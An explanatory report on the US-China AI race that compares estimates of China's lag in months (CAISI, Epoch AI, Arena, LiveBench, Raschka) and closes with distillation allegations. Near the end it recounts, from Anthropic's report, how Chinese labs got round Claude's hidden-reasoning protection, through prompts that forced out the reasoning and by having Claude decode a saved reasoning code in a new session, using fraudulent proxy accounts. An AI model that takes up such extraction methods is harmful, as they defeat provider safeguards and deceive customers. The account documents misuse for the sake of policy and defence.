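# The US-China AI race: how large the American lead is, and whether its size matters for safety and policy

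## What does it mean to say that China is months behind in AI?

The United States and China are far ahead of every other country in artificial intelligence (AI). People often express the gap between the two as a length of time, but their figures vary widely. In November 2025 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI chips, said that "China is nanoseconds behind America in AI" (Axios, *Nvidia CEO says China on track "to win the AI race"*). Six months later, after testing a new model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, the US government's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), put China about eight months behind (CAISI, 2026).

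Huang, who has long argued for access to the Chinese market, was using "nanoseconds" as a figure of speech for "very close". CAISI had given the same tests to models from both countries and compared their release dates. In the month of Huang's remark, it also tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, and found it the most capable Chinese model up to then, but still behind the leading American ones.

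### A lead in time

Suppose an American company releases model A in August and a Chinese company releases model B the following April. If B can do what A can, and no earlier Chinese model could, the American lead at that level of ability is eight months.

CAISI measured DeepSeek's lag in this way. It judged DeepSeek's V4 Pro, released in April 2026, to be about as capable as GPT-5, which the American company OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's testing body, uses the same measure. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 465* that two recent Chinese models performed like American ones from four to seven months earlier in UK AISI's comparison of hacking skills. UK AISI was comparing models that anyone can download with models that companies keep on their own servers, but the downloadable ones happened to be Chinese.

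In symbols, the lead at a level of capability c is

L(c) = t_China(c) − t_US(c)

where each t is the date on which a country's publicly released models first reached c. Because the lead depends on c, China can be eight months behind at one kind of task and two months behind at another. The subtraction also works only for levels that both countries have already reached. In April 2026 nobody could measure how long China would take to match the best American model of April 2026, because that date lay in the future. Anyone who uses "eight months" as a forecast is assuming that the two countries will go on moving at a similar pace.

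Some published gaps measure performance, not time. In October 2026, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference between the two countries' top models at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. Closing that gap might take a week or a year, depending on how hard the last few points are to gain, so the figure neither confirms nor contradicts an estimate in months.

### The companies and their models

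The frontier consists of the most capable AI models at a given time. Among American companies, OpenAI (which makes the GPT models), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini) have done the most to set it. Meta and SpaceXAI also build frontier models. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts the three American "champions" with a changing group of dozens of labs in China. The best known are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (Kimi), Z.ai (GLM) and Alibaba (Qwen).

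Moonshot had the best Chinese model in November 2025, DeepSeek in April 2026, and Moonshot again in July. A lag in months therefore measures the gap between the two countries rather than between any two companies. If an American lab outpaces one Chinese rival, another may take that rival's place.

Most of the leading Chinese models are open-weight, which means that their developers publish the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine how it behaves. Anyone can then download the model, run it on their own machines and modify it. Most of the top American models are closed, so customers pay to use them without getting a copy. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes the Chinese approach as a commercial strategy in which companies give the model away, let software develop around it, and charge for services and support.

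### Four different leads

"The American lead" can refer to the best models, to chips and computing power, to the use of AI across the economy, or to its use by the armed forces. Governments distinguish between these when they look closely. In *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, assessed chips, computing power and models separately and found the United States ahead in each. It discussed China's military projects separately.

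Estimates of China's lag in months nearly always refer to models. Chinese models may be this close partly because they learn from American ones. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have reported that Chinese developers use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one so that it cheaply gains some of the stronger model's ability. Brookings considers this only a partial explanation, since Chinese labs also publish real technical advances that let them do more with fewer chips.

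The gap in compute, the computing power needed to train and run models, is far wider. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that 72% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including Chinese-made chips. Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Its data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

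Much of this difference is deliberate, because American export controls limit the sale of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Relaxing the controls could narrow the difference quickly. The Council on Foreign Relations estimated that if the United States exported three million Nvidia H200 chips in 2026, China would gain an amount of computing power that its own chipmakers could not match before 2028 or 2029. Some chips also reach China despite the controls. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total compute, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

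Electricity is the exception to America's lead in hardware. Fortune (2025) reported Huang's view that China's energy capacity was growing "straight up" while America's stayed fairly flat. It also reported that he called Nvidia "generations ahead" of China in chip technology, only weeks after his remark about nanoseconds. Those two remarks are compatible if the one about nanoseconds referred to models and the other to chips, but PC Gamer reported an earlier interview in which Huang applied "nanoseconds behind" to chipmaking as well.

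AI use across the economy is harder to measure. Microsoft estimated that 26.3% of working-age Americans and 15.4% of working-age Chinese used AI tools, according to Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026). Neither country was near the top; the United Arab Emirates led with 59.4%. The American share reached 31.3% in the first quarter of 2026, and Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) ranked the United States 21st in the world. Microsoft bases these estimates on activity on its own platforms, and Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns that they cover parts of China poorly, so the Chinese figure is less reliable than the American one.

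Counting users also misses most of what Beijing is trying to do with its "AI Plus" initiative, which promotes AI in manufacturing, health care, education and scientific research. Brookings judges that China has a sizable advantage in physical applications such as delivery vehicles and humanoid robots, because Chinese firms can build the hardware cheaply and in bulk. Chinese models have also overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. It is therefore not obvious which country leads in adoption.

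Military use is the hardest of the four to compare, since armed forces do not publish their systems for outsiders to test. USCC listed Chinese work on unmanned vehicles, data processing, decision-making and "cognitive warfare", which targets what an opponent thinks and believes. A lead in models does not automatically become a military lead, because an army has to buy the systems, adapt them and learn to rely on them. *America's AI Action Plan*, published by the White House, lists the adoption of AI in the Department of Defense separately from building better models.

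The answer can depend on the measure. A week after Huang's remark, two London academics took opposite sides in Starrs and Slabaugh (2025), *Will China win the AI race?* Greg Slabaugh, who thought China would probably win, pointed to a leading computer vision conference where half of all authors worked at Chinese institutions and 17% at American ones. Sean Starrs, who disagreed, noted that the ten most valuable listed AI firms were all American, and cited figures that put US compute at about a hundred times China's. (Epoch AI's compute shares imply about seven times, so even the hardware numbers are very uncertain.) None of these figures can be converted into a lag in months.

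### How AI became a race

Governments were describing AI as an international competition years before ChatGPT. In July 2017 China's State Council issued a national plan, translated into English by Creemers, Webster and colleagues (2017) in *Full Translation*. The council wanted China to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, to lead the world in some technologies by 2025, and to be "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. It also aimed to seize a first-mover advantage and strengthen national defence. But it conceded that China was behind, with few major original results in basic theory, core algorithms or high-end chips.

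How much the plan challenged the United States depends on how one reads Chinese planning documents. Rogier Creemers, one of the plan's translators, saw it as a product of China's tradition of central planning and "not a moonshot" (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*). Many of the plan's targets concern the size of an industry, such as growing the core AI sector to more than one trillion yuan by 2030.

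In November 2024, USCC recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program", a reference to the wartime effort that built the atomic bomb, to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. The commission wanted long-term government contracts for AI, cloud and data centre companies, and a top defence-priority rating for the things they need. This was its leading recommendation, although it also found that the United States was ahead in models and that China's success was mixed. Critics objected at once, and the Obsolete Newsletter, written by a journalist who covers AI politics, called the evidence for a militarised race "threadbare".

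The USCC defined AGI as AI that is at least as good as humans in every cognitive domain and "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". That definition is very demanding. AGI more often means AI that matches capable humans at most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all of them.

The distinction matters because the argument for getting there first usually rests on what happens between the two. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) opposes such a race but describes the reasoning behind it. Once AI can do the research that improves AI, each generation could help build a better one, and capability could rise very fast in an "intelligence explosion". The first country to go through this might gain a decisive advantage, a technological lead large enough to impose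 its will on every rival. If so, a few months could matter a great deal. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* rejects the premise, arguing that AI development has no finish line and that competitors will copy whatever the leader builds. It notes that the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years.

In January 2025, two months after the commission's report, DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up little known outside the field, made the race look much closer by releasing R1, a model that cost less than comparable American ones. US technology stocks lost about a trillion dollars in value. By February, Axios (2025) reported that both American parties broadly wanted to outcompete China, while neither the Trump administration nor Congress intended to regulate AI companies much.

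In July 2025 the administration made the race official policy. *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (Ford, 2025) noted that the plan's full title began with "Winning the Race". The plan's opening line describes America as competing for "global dominance" in AI. The plan also directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models and assess the state of the competition, which led the US government to publish an estimate of the lag in months. The official measurement therefore followed from the race framing, which does not make it wrong but helps explain why a testing body reports its results as a distance between two countries.

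On 16 July 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which came third in the world on one independent ranking. American officials and executives had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind, but Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) declared the "commanding lead" gone. In a preliminary assessment, however, UK AISI and CAISI found the model well below the newest frontier models at hacking tasks. By mid-September, newer American models had pushed Kimi K3 down to ninth, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

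Estimates of the American lead differ. Asia Society had put it at two to three months in 2026; in late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gave a figure of up to nine months. People also disagree about what the lead implies. President Donald Trump, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, has proclaimed that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Others see the closeness of the race as a reason for both countries to put safety ahead of speed. These disputes involve two questions that are often answered together but need separate answers: how large is the American lead, and what follows from its size?

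## How is the gap measured, and how large is it?

Estimates of the gap in months start from benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks that a tester can mark right or wrong. The tester runs many models on the same benchmarks, combines each model's results into a single score, and compares release dates. Every step involves choices, and in 2026, people who chose differently put China anywhere from just over one month to eight months behind.

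### From scores to months

CAISI at first published scores without converting them into a lead in time. In September 2025, it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department houses CAISI, described DeepSeek as "trailing far behind".

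CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking that November and found it only a modest improvement. The model solved 40% of the tasks in Cybench, a hacking benchmark, compared with 73.5% for GPT-5, but it narrowly beat GPT-5 on one of two sets of competition mathematics. A reader could conclude that China was far behind or that it had caught up, depending on the benchmark.

For DeepSeek V4 Pro, in May 2026, CAISI put all the results on one scale. It used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates how able students are and how hard exam questions are from the same set of marks. Here the models are the students and the benchmark tasks are the questions. Each model i has an ability θ_i, each task j has a difficulty δ_j, and the probability that the model solves the task is

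p_ij = σ(θ_i − δ_j)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the successes and failures on record. Models need not all have taken the same tests, provided that enough of them overlap, so CAISI could place 35 models on one scale using 16 benchmarks, some of them old. V4 Pro itself took nine.

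The formula makes it easy to compare two models. The odds of solving a task, p/(1 − p), equal e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels out and the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in ability. CAISI reports ability in points, scaled so that 400 points multiply the odds by ten, as in the Elo ratings that chess players use. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, scored 1260 and V4 Pro scored 800, so the ratio of their odds was

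10^((1260 − 800)/400) = 10^1.15 ≈ 14

On a task that V4 Pro solves 50% of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. On one that V4 Pro solves 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 61% of the time. Each model's score has a margin of error of 28 points, so GPT-5.5's odds of success could be between about 11 and 18 times V4 Pro's.

To convert points to months, CAISI plotted every score against the model's release date. The American model with the score closest to V4 Pro's was GPT-5, which gives the eight-month lag. CAISI also drew a straight line through each country's record-setting models, and the American line ran roughly eight months ahead of the Chinese one. If GPT-5 also scored about 800, American models gained the other 460 points in under nine months. At that pace, a 50-point error in a Chinese model's score would change its estimated lag by about a month.

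### Which tests count

CAISI gave equal weight to five domains (hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and equal weight to each test within a domain. The weighting affects the size of the measured gap because V4 Pro was much weaker in some domains than in others.

It nearly matched GPT-5.5 on three sets of competition mathematics, where it scored 96% or 97% and GPT-5.5 scored between 96% and 100%, but it trailed by more than 30 percentage points on three other tests. It scored 32% against 71% on a set of hacking challenges; 46% against 79% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles; and 44% against 78% on PortBench, which tests whether a model can rewrite a program in another programming language.

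PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles were also the two tests that CAISI regarded as uncontaminated. Once a benchmark is public, its questions and answers can end up in a model's training data, and developers can tune a model to do well on it. CAISI built PortBench and has not published it. For ARC-AGI-2, CAISI used puzzles that the ARC Prize Foundation keeps private, apart from limited sharing with third parties.

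By contrast, on the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own technical report, V4 Pro was about as capable as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old. CAISI reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly, so a faulty set-up probably does not explain the difference between the two sets of results. CAISI had also committed to its list of benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked the ones on which V4 Pro turned out to do badly.

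The same disagreement arose over the next leading Chinese model, GLM-5.2. Its developer, Z.ai, placed it between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, but CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) put it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

One explanation is that Chinese models do better on public benchmarks than their general ability warrants. *How far behind are open models?* supports this by comparing open and closed models on 17 benchmarks, eight private and nine public. Open models trailed by roughly eight to ten months on the private benchmarks and four to six on the public ones. The comparison includes models from any country, but the best open models are mostly Chinese.

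Secrecy cannot be the whole explanation, though, because V4 Pro scored less than half as much as GPT-5.5 on the hacking challenges, which are public. Chinese models may be weaker at some kinds of work, particularly long tasks that require them to use tools and correct their own mistakes. If so, the size of the gap depends on how much weight a measure gives to such work.

CAISI's choice of tests is open to criticism on those grounds. Committing to a list in advance prevents cherry-picking afterwards, but it does not show that the list was fair. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb used another reasonable list, the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and found a much smaller gap for the same model, with V4 Pro just 2.2 months behind. The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, objects to any index whose makers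 choose the weights by hand. scaling01 was criticizing Artificial Analysis, but the objection applies just as much to CAISI's five equally weighted domains.

CAISI's later results show how much the choice of tests matters. It found GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, level with GPT-5.2 from the previous December, a lag of about six months. That is two months shorter than its estimate for V4 Pro, but the two Chinese models scored within about two percentage points of each other on seven of the eight tests for which CAISI published both scores. GLM-5.2 was clearly better only at the hacking challenges, where it scored 39% to V4 Pro's 32%.

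CAISI also changed the tests between the two evaluations. The GLM-5.2 results included a new hacking benchmark but not the abstract puzzles, on which V4 Pro had done badly. Some of the apparent progress probably comes from those changes. The mathematics scores also depended on the wording of the prompt, and were 5–10% lower without special instructions supplied by Z.ai.

The gap is also hard to track over several years because tests that separated the best models in 2023 are too easy to separate those of 2026. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, therefore divides the history into eras and uses benchmarks that mattered in each one. This makes each comparison fairer but the eras harder to compare with each other.

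### The longest record

Epoch AI has the longest published series for the two countries. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) also uses item response theory, but it estimates both how difficult each benchmark is and how sharply scores on it rise with ability. That reduces the need to choose weights by hand. Epoch AI found that, by this measure, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

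Epoch calculates the lag for every day in the period. It takes the best Chinese model available that day, finds the most recent leading American model that it has matched or beaten, and counts the time since that American model's release. Scores within one point of each other count as equal. The maximum lag was 14 months, in May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023.

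DeepSeek's R1, which shook stock markets after its release on 20 January 2025, shows how the gap is calculated and how rough the calculation is. R1 has an ECI score of 139.3. OpenAI had released o1-preview and o1-mini on 12 September 2024, with scores of 135.3 and 136.4, and the full o1 on 17 December, with 142.3. R1 therefore scored above the September models but below the December one. The gap is 130 days counting from September, or a little over four months, which matches the smallest gap Epoch reports, but 34 days counting from December.

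Both counts are defensible, because R1 scored between the two American releases and no American model had exactly its score. The scores are also uncertain. Epoch's published bounds for R1, presumably a 95% confidence interval, run from 136.9 to 141.2 and overlap with those of o1-mini and o1. A lag quoted to the nearest month is often more precise than the data allow, especially when companies release models several months apart.

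Epoch AI's newer figures compare open-weight models with closed ones, rather than Chinese models with American ones. Epoch found that the best open models have been four months behind on average since January 2026. It notes that the two comparisons usually give similar answers.

### Why "3 percent" says little

Some of the most widely quoted figures are percentages. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, quoted by Business Today (2026), stated that the performance gap between the two countries "has effectively closed", with the best American model leading by 2.7% in March 2026. The 2.7% figure is based on scores from Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Anthropic's top model had 1503 points and the best Chinese model had 1464.

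Arena scores work like chess ratings, so the 39-point difference has a clear meaning. The expected win rate of the stronger model is

1/(1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.56

Voters who had to choose between the two would prefer the American model about 56% of the time, which is a small advantage. But 2.7% is the wrong way to describe it, because the zero on Arena's scale is arbitrary, like zero degrees Celsius. Adding 1,000 points to every score would shrink the "gap" to 1.6%, and subtracting 1,000 would raise it to 8.4%, though the win rate would still be 56% in both cases.

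Arena also captures only part of a model's ability, because people voting on everyday questions may not notice differences that appear when models have to find a software flaw or work on a program for hours. This helps explain why Stanford reported that the two countries had "traded the lead multiple times" since early 2025, while Epoch found an American model in front throughout.

Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial data company, has published percentages for the gap that have shrunk over time. According to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, the gap averaged 10% to 15% over a year, then fell to 9% in May 2026 and 6% in June. China Daily reported the latest figure, 3%, in October. That figure is based on scores on the LiveBench benchmark, where DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4, according to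 凤凰网's *DeepSeek新模型V4.1 Flash发力，中美顶尖AI模型跑分差距缩至3%* (2026).

These percentages are better founded than Stanford's, because a score of zero on LiveBench means the model got nothing right. But the size of the gap still depends on how hard the questions are. For example, CAISI found that V4 Pro was 3% behind GPT-5.5 on one of the mathematics sets and 44% behind on PortBench. Gaps also tend to shrink as scores approach 100, since the leader has less room to improve.

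The October gap looks larger when measured by mistakes instead of correct answers. V4.1 Flash lost 18.9 points and Anthropic's model lost 16.6, so the Chinese model lost about 14% more. V4.1 Flash ranked sixth on LiveBench, and only three of the top 15 models were Chinese. Still, the fall in the score gap from 15% to 3% is good evidence that Chinese models improved quickly on this benchmark.

### Kimi K3

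The arrival of Kimi K3 in July 2026 tested all these methods. Axios declared that the American lead was gone, relying largely on Arena, where Kimi K3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at building web pages. It had also finished ahead of Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in the general text ranking. Analysts told the South China Morning Post that the model could narrow the gap to "weeks" (Shen, 2026, *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*).

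Moonshot's own results also looked strong. Its model beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks the company published, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. But as scaling01 pointed out, 24 of the 35 tested vision or agentic work, in which a model carries out a task in many steps. None covered hacking, biology or chemistry, and there was little serious mathematics.

Independent tests justified much of the excitement about Kimi K3. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) gave the model 57 points on the firm's Intelligence Index, about level with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Kimi K3 came second only to Fable 5 on a separate benchmark of office work, which required models to produce files such as spreadsheets and presentations from thousands of input files. The firm keeps that benchmark entirely private, so training on leaked questions can't explain the result, which is the best evidence against the view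 that Chinese models do well only on public tests. However, Kimi K3 was slow, taking nearly an hour per task, and cost more to run than Opus 4.8.

Kimi K3 did less well on other tests. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old. In the joint British and American test, it was well behind the leaders at hacking.

Using both kinds of evidence, scaling01 estimated two lags for Kimi K3. On the Artificial Analysis index, the model scored between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, which launched 49 and 37 days before it, so it was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. Epoch had not yet published an ECI score for Kimi K3, so scaling01 calculated a score of 155.5 from the available results. This placed it between GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, or 4.4 to 5.3 months behind.

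The choice of index changed the estimated gap by more than three months. Agentic work and short programming tasks, Kimi K3's strengths, make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index by scaling01's count. The ECI covers a wider range of abilities, including mathematics, where Kimi K3 was weak. A company choosing a model to write software or prepare reports could rightly have considered Kimi K3 close to the best available, but the claim that China had caught up in general was wrong.

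### Is the gap growing or shrinking?

Several sources suggest that China is catching up. On the Artificial Analysis index, yaroslavvb found that open models' lag peaked at nearly ten months around the release of DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and has since fallen to between 2 and 3.5 months. UK AISI found that the gap in hacking skills was narrowing. Zhang Yaqin, who heads an AI institute at Tsinghua University, told China Daily that China had been two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough and was now two to three months behind.

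Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people, and reaches a similar conclusion. Open models were about 4.4 months behind, but their task length was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months.

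Other evidence suggests the gap has widened since January 2025. *How far behind are open models?* dates the smallest gap to that month, when R1 came out, and Epoch's scores fit that account. On the day of R1's release, the best American model was 3 points ahead on the ECI. By December 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 and the best Chinese model about 145.3, a difference of nearly 9 points. Open models trailed closed ones by an average of 8 points in 2026, though Mozilla put the gap at 5 on 1 September.

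The trend therefore depends heavily on the starting date. The gap has shrunk a great deal since late 2024, just before R1, but it has grown since R1. The unit also matters, because if American models improve faster than before, a constant lag of four months represents a growing difference in what the models can do.

The disagreement widens when the trends are extended into the future. On the Artificial Analysis index, scaling01 projected that Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027, but found no date at which they would do so on the ECI. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not release it to the general public. The ECI trend implied that a Chinese model would match it in March 2027, a lag of 11 months, which is about twice the backward-looking figure for Kimi K3. Both projections assume that the labs keep improving at their recent rates, and both rest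 on a small number of models.

Timing may explain much of the confusion about the size of the gap. The lag is smallest on the day a strong Chinese model comes out, then grows by a day each day until a better one replaces it. Articles about the gap tend to appear just after such a release, when China looks closest. An average over many months, like Epoch's, avoids this problem but is slow to reflect a real change in pace.

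### Where things stood at the end of 2026

Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came close to the top closed models and then fell further behind within six weeks. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points on the Intelligence Index when it became available on 23 October. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58, while Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon all had 53. By 4 December, it was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

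Scores on this index are hard to compare over time because Artificial Analysis changes the tests in it. That is probably why Kimi K3.1 Pro scored lower in October than the older Kimi K3 had in July. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning researcher Raschka (2026) avoided this problem by using the firm's Progress Index, which keeps all models on a common scale. For each major open model, he counted back from the day its weights became public to the first closed model that had scored at least as high.

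Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November, 64 days after Fable 5.1 had reached the same level. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because no better open model had appeared. The best American model by then was Claude Fable 5.2, with 368 points to Kimi's 337. By the same method, R1 was 130 days behind when it came out, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind.

Raschka was comparing open models with closed ones, which can overstate how far China is behind. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own service 12 days before making it available to download. A comparison between countries would count from the earlier date, which cuts the lag at release to 52 days. The method also leaves out any Chinese model whose weights are not public, so China's true lag on this index could be smaller than 93 days but not larger. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so China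 led the United States in open models by about three months.

In late November, Ahmed said Chinese models "may fall behind" by up to nine months, about three times Raschka's figure. The two do not contradict each other, because Ahmed's figure is an upper limit.

Most estimates that cover a broad range of abilities and use public release dates fall between three and six months for the second half of 2026. Figures of one or two months come from the days after a Chinese release, or from indexes that give more weight to programming and office work. CAISI's estimate of eight months was based on a spring model and a set of tests that included more of what Chinese models do badly. A reasonable single estimate is four months, plus or minus two.

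| Measure | Date | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, US and China | 2023 to late 2025 | ECI, lag calculated for every day | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
| Stanford AI Index | March 2026 | Votes on Arena, 1503 against 1464 | 2.7%, or a 56% win rate |
| DeepSeek on V4 Pro | April 2026 | Benchmarks chosen by the company | About 2 months |
| CAISI on DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | Nine tests in five equally weighted domains, two of them not public | About 8 months |
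| yaroslavvb on DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2026 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 2.2 months |
| CAISI on GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Similar method with a changed set of tests | About 6 months |
| scaling01 on Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| scaling01 on Kimi K3 | July 2026 | The author's own estimate of its ECI score | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Epoch AI, open and closed models | Since January 2026 | ECI | 4 months on average |
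| Bloomberg Intelligence | October 2026 | LiveBench, 81.1 against 83.4 | About 3%, not convertible into months |
| Raschka on Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 December 2026 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index, open against closed models | 93 days, up from 64 when the weights came out |

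## What does a figure in months leave out?

The estimate of about four months compares models that the public can use. American companies also have stronger unreleased models and many more chips, so the figure understates their lead in those respects. Chinese companies are often ahead in cheap models that customers can adapt themselves. The figure also leaves out how the Chinese models came to be so close, which matters because a country that keeps up by copying may find it hard to overtake.

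### Unreleased models

Every AI company finishes a model some time before releasing it. Suppose American companies hold their models back for d_US months on average and Chinese companies for d_China months. The lead between the models that actually exist is then

L_internal = L_public + d_US − d_China

If the lead measured by public releases is four months, and American companies wait three months longer than Chinese ones to release their models, the real lead is seven months. If both wait equally long, the four-month figure is right.

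The best evidence on the American delay comes from *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and were struggling to make them safe enough to release. The sources were anonymous, but some of the unreleased models have produced results that anyone can inspect. An Anthropic mathematician used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of mathematical problems.

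Counting unreleased models could roughly double the measured lead, judging by Anthropic's unreleased Mythos Preview. On Epoch AI's index, the projected wait for a Chinese model to match it was 11 months, about twice Kimi K3's lag behind the public American models.

Outsiders know much less about what Chinese labs hold back. Anthropic caught one of them, MiniMax, copying from Claude to train a model it had not yet launched, so they certainly have unreleased models. Companies that give models away to win users have a reason to release them quickly, which suggests a short delay, but a Chinese lab with a breakthrough might keep it secret. The public figure is therefore probably too low, though nobody outside the companies can check by how much.

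The figure in months could also become more misleading. Mills reported that people at both American companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If they did, Chinese models would appear to catch up even if the real gap were growing.

### How distillation works

Distillation trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. In the original 2015 technique, the student learned to match the probabilities that the teacher assigned to all the possible answers. A company with only paid access to a rival's model usually can't see all those probabilities, so it collects the model's text instead. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* therefore describes today's distillation as training on synthetic data.

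The developer sends the teacher a prompt x and records its answer y as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words. Training then adjusts the student to reduce

loss = −Σ_t log p_student(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1))

The loss is high when the student gives a low probability to the teacher's next token. Reducing it over many answers makes the student respond more like the teacher.

The teacher's step-by-step reasoning is especially useful because it shows the student how to reach an answer. Anthropic tries to hide this reasoning, but its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes several ways around the protection. Alibaba added an instruction to each request that made Claude write out its reasoning before answering. Claude also returned a code in place of its hidden reasoning, and Moonshot and DeepSeek saved this code, opened a new session and got Claude to turn it back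 into text.

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. The labs reached it through proxy services, which open thousands of accounts using false identities and stolen payment cards.

### The allegations and the replies

*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of conducting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's restrictions. By September, Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese labs and reporting much larger numbers.

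| Lab | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Z.ai | Not named | Over 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 in 20 days |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count |
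| SenseTime | Not named | No count; bought transcripts from data vendors |

Some of the September allegations go beyond copying. Anthropic said that Moonshot secretly sent almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days, showed the customers Claude's answers as if they came from Kimi, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training.

The issue had become political in July, a week after Kimi K3 came out, when Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, alleged that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable 5 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). In September, a joint cybersecurity advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) named six firms, called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of their development strategy, and said the Chinese government probably knew. At the end of the month, OpenAI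 also accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

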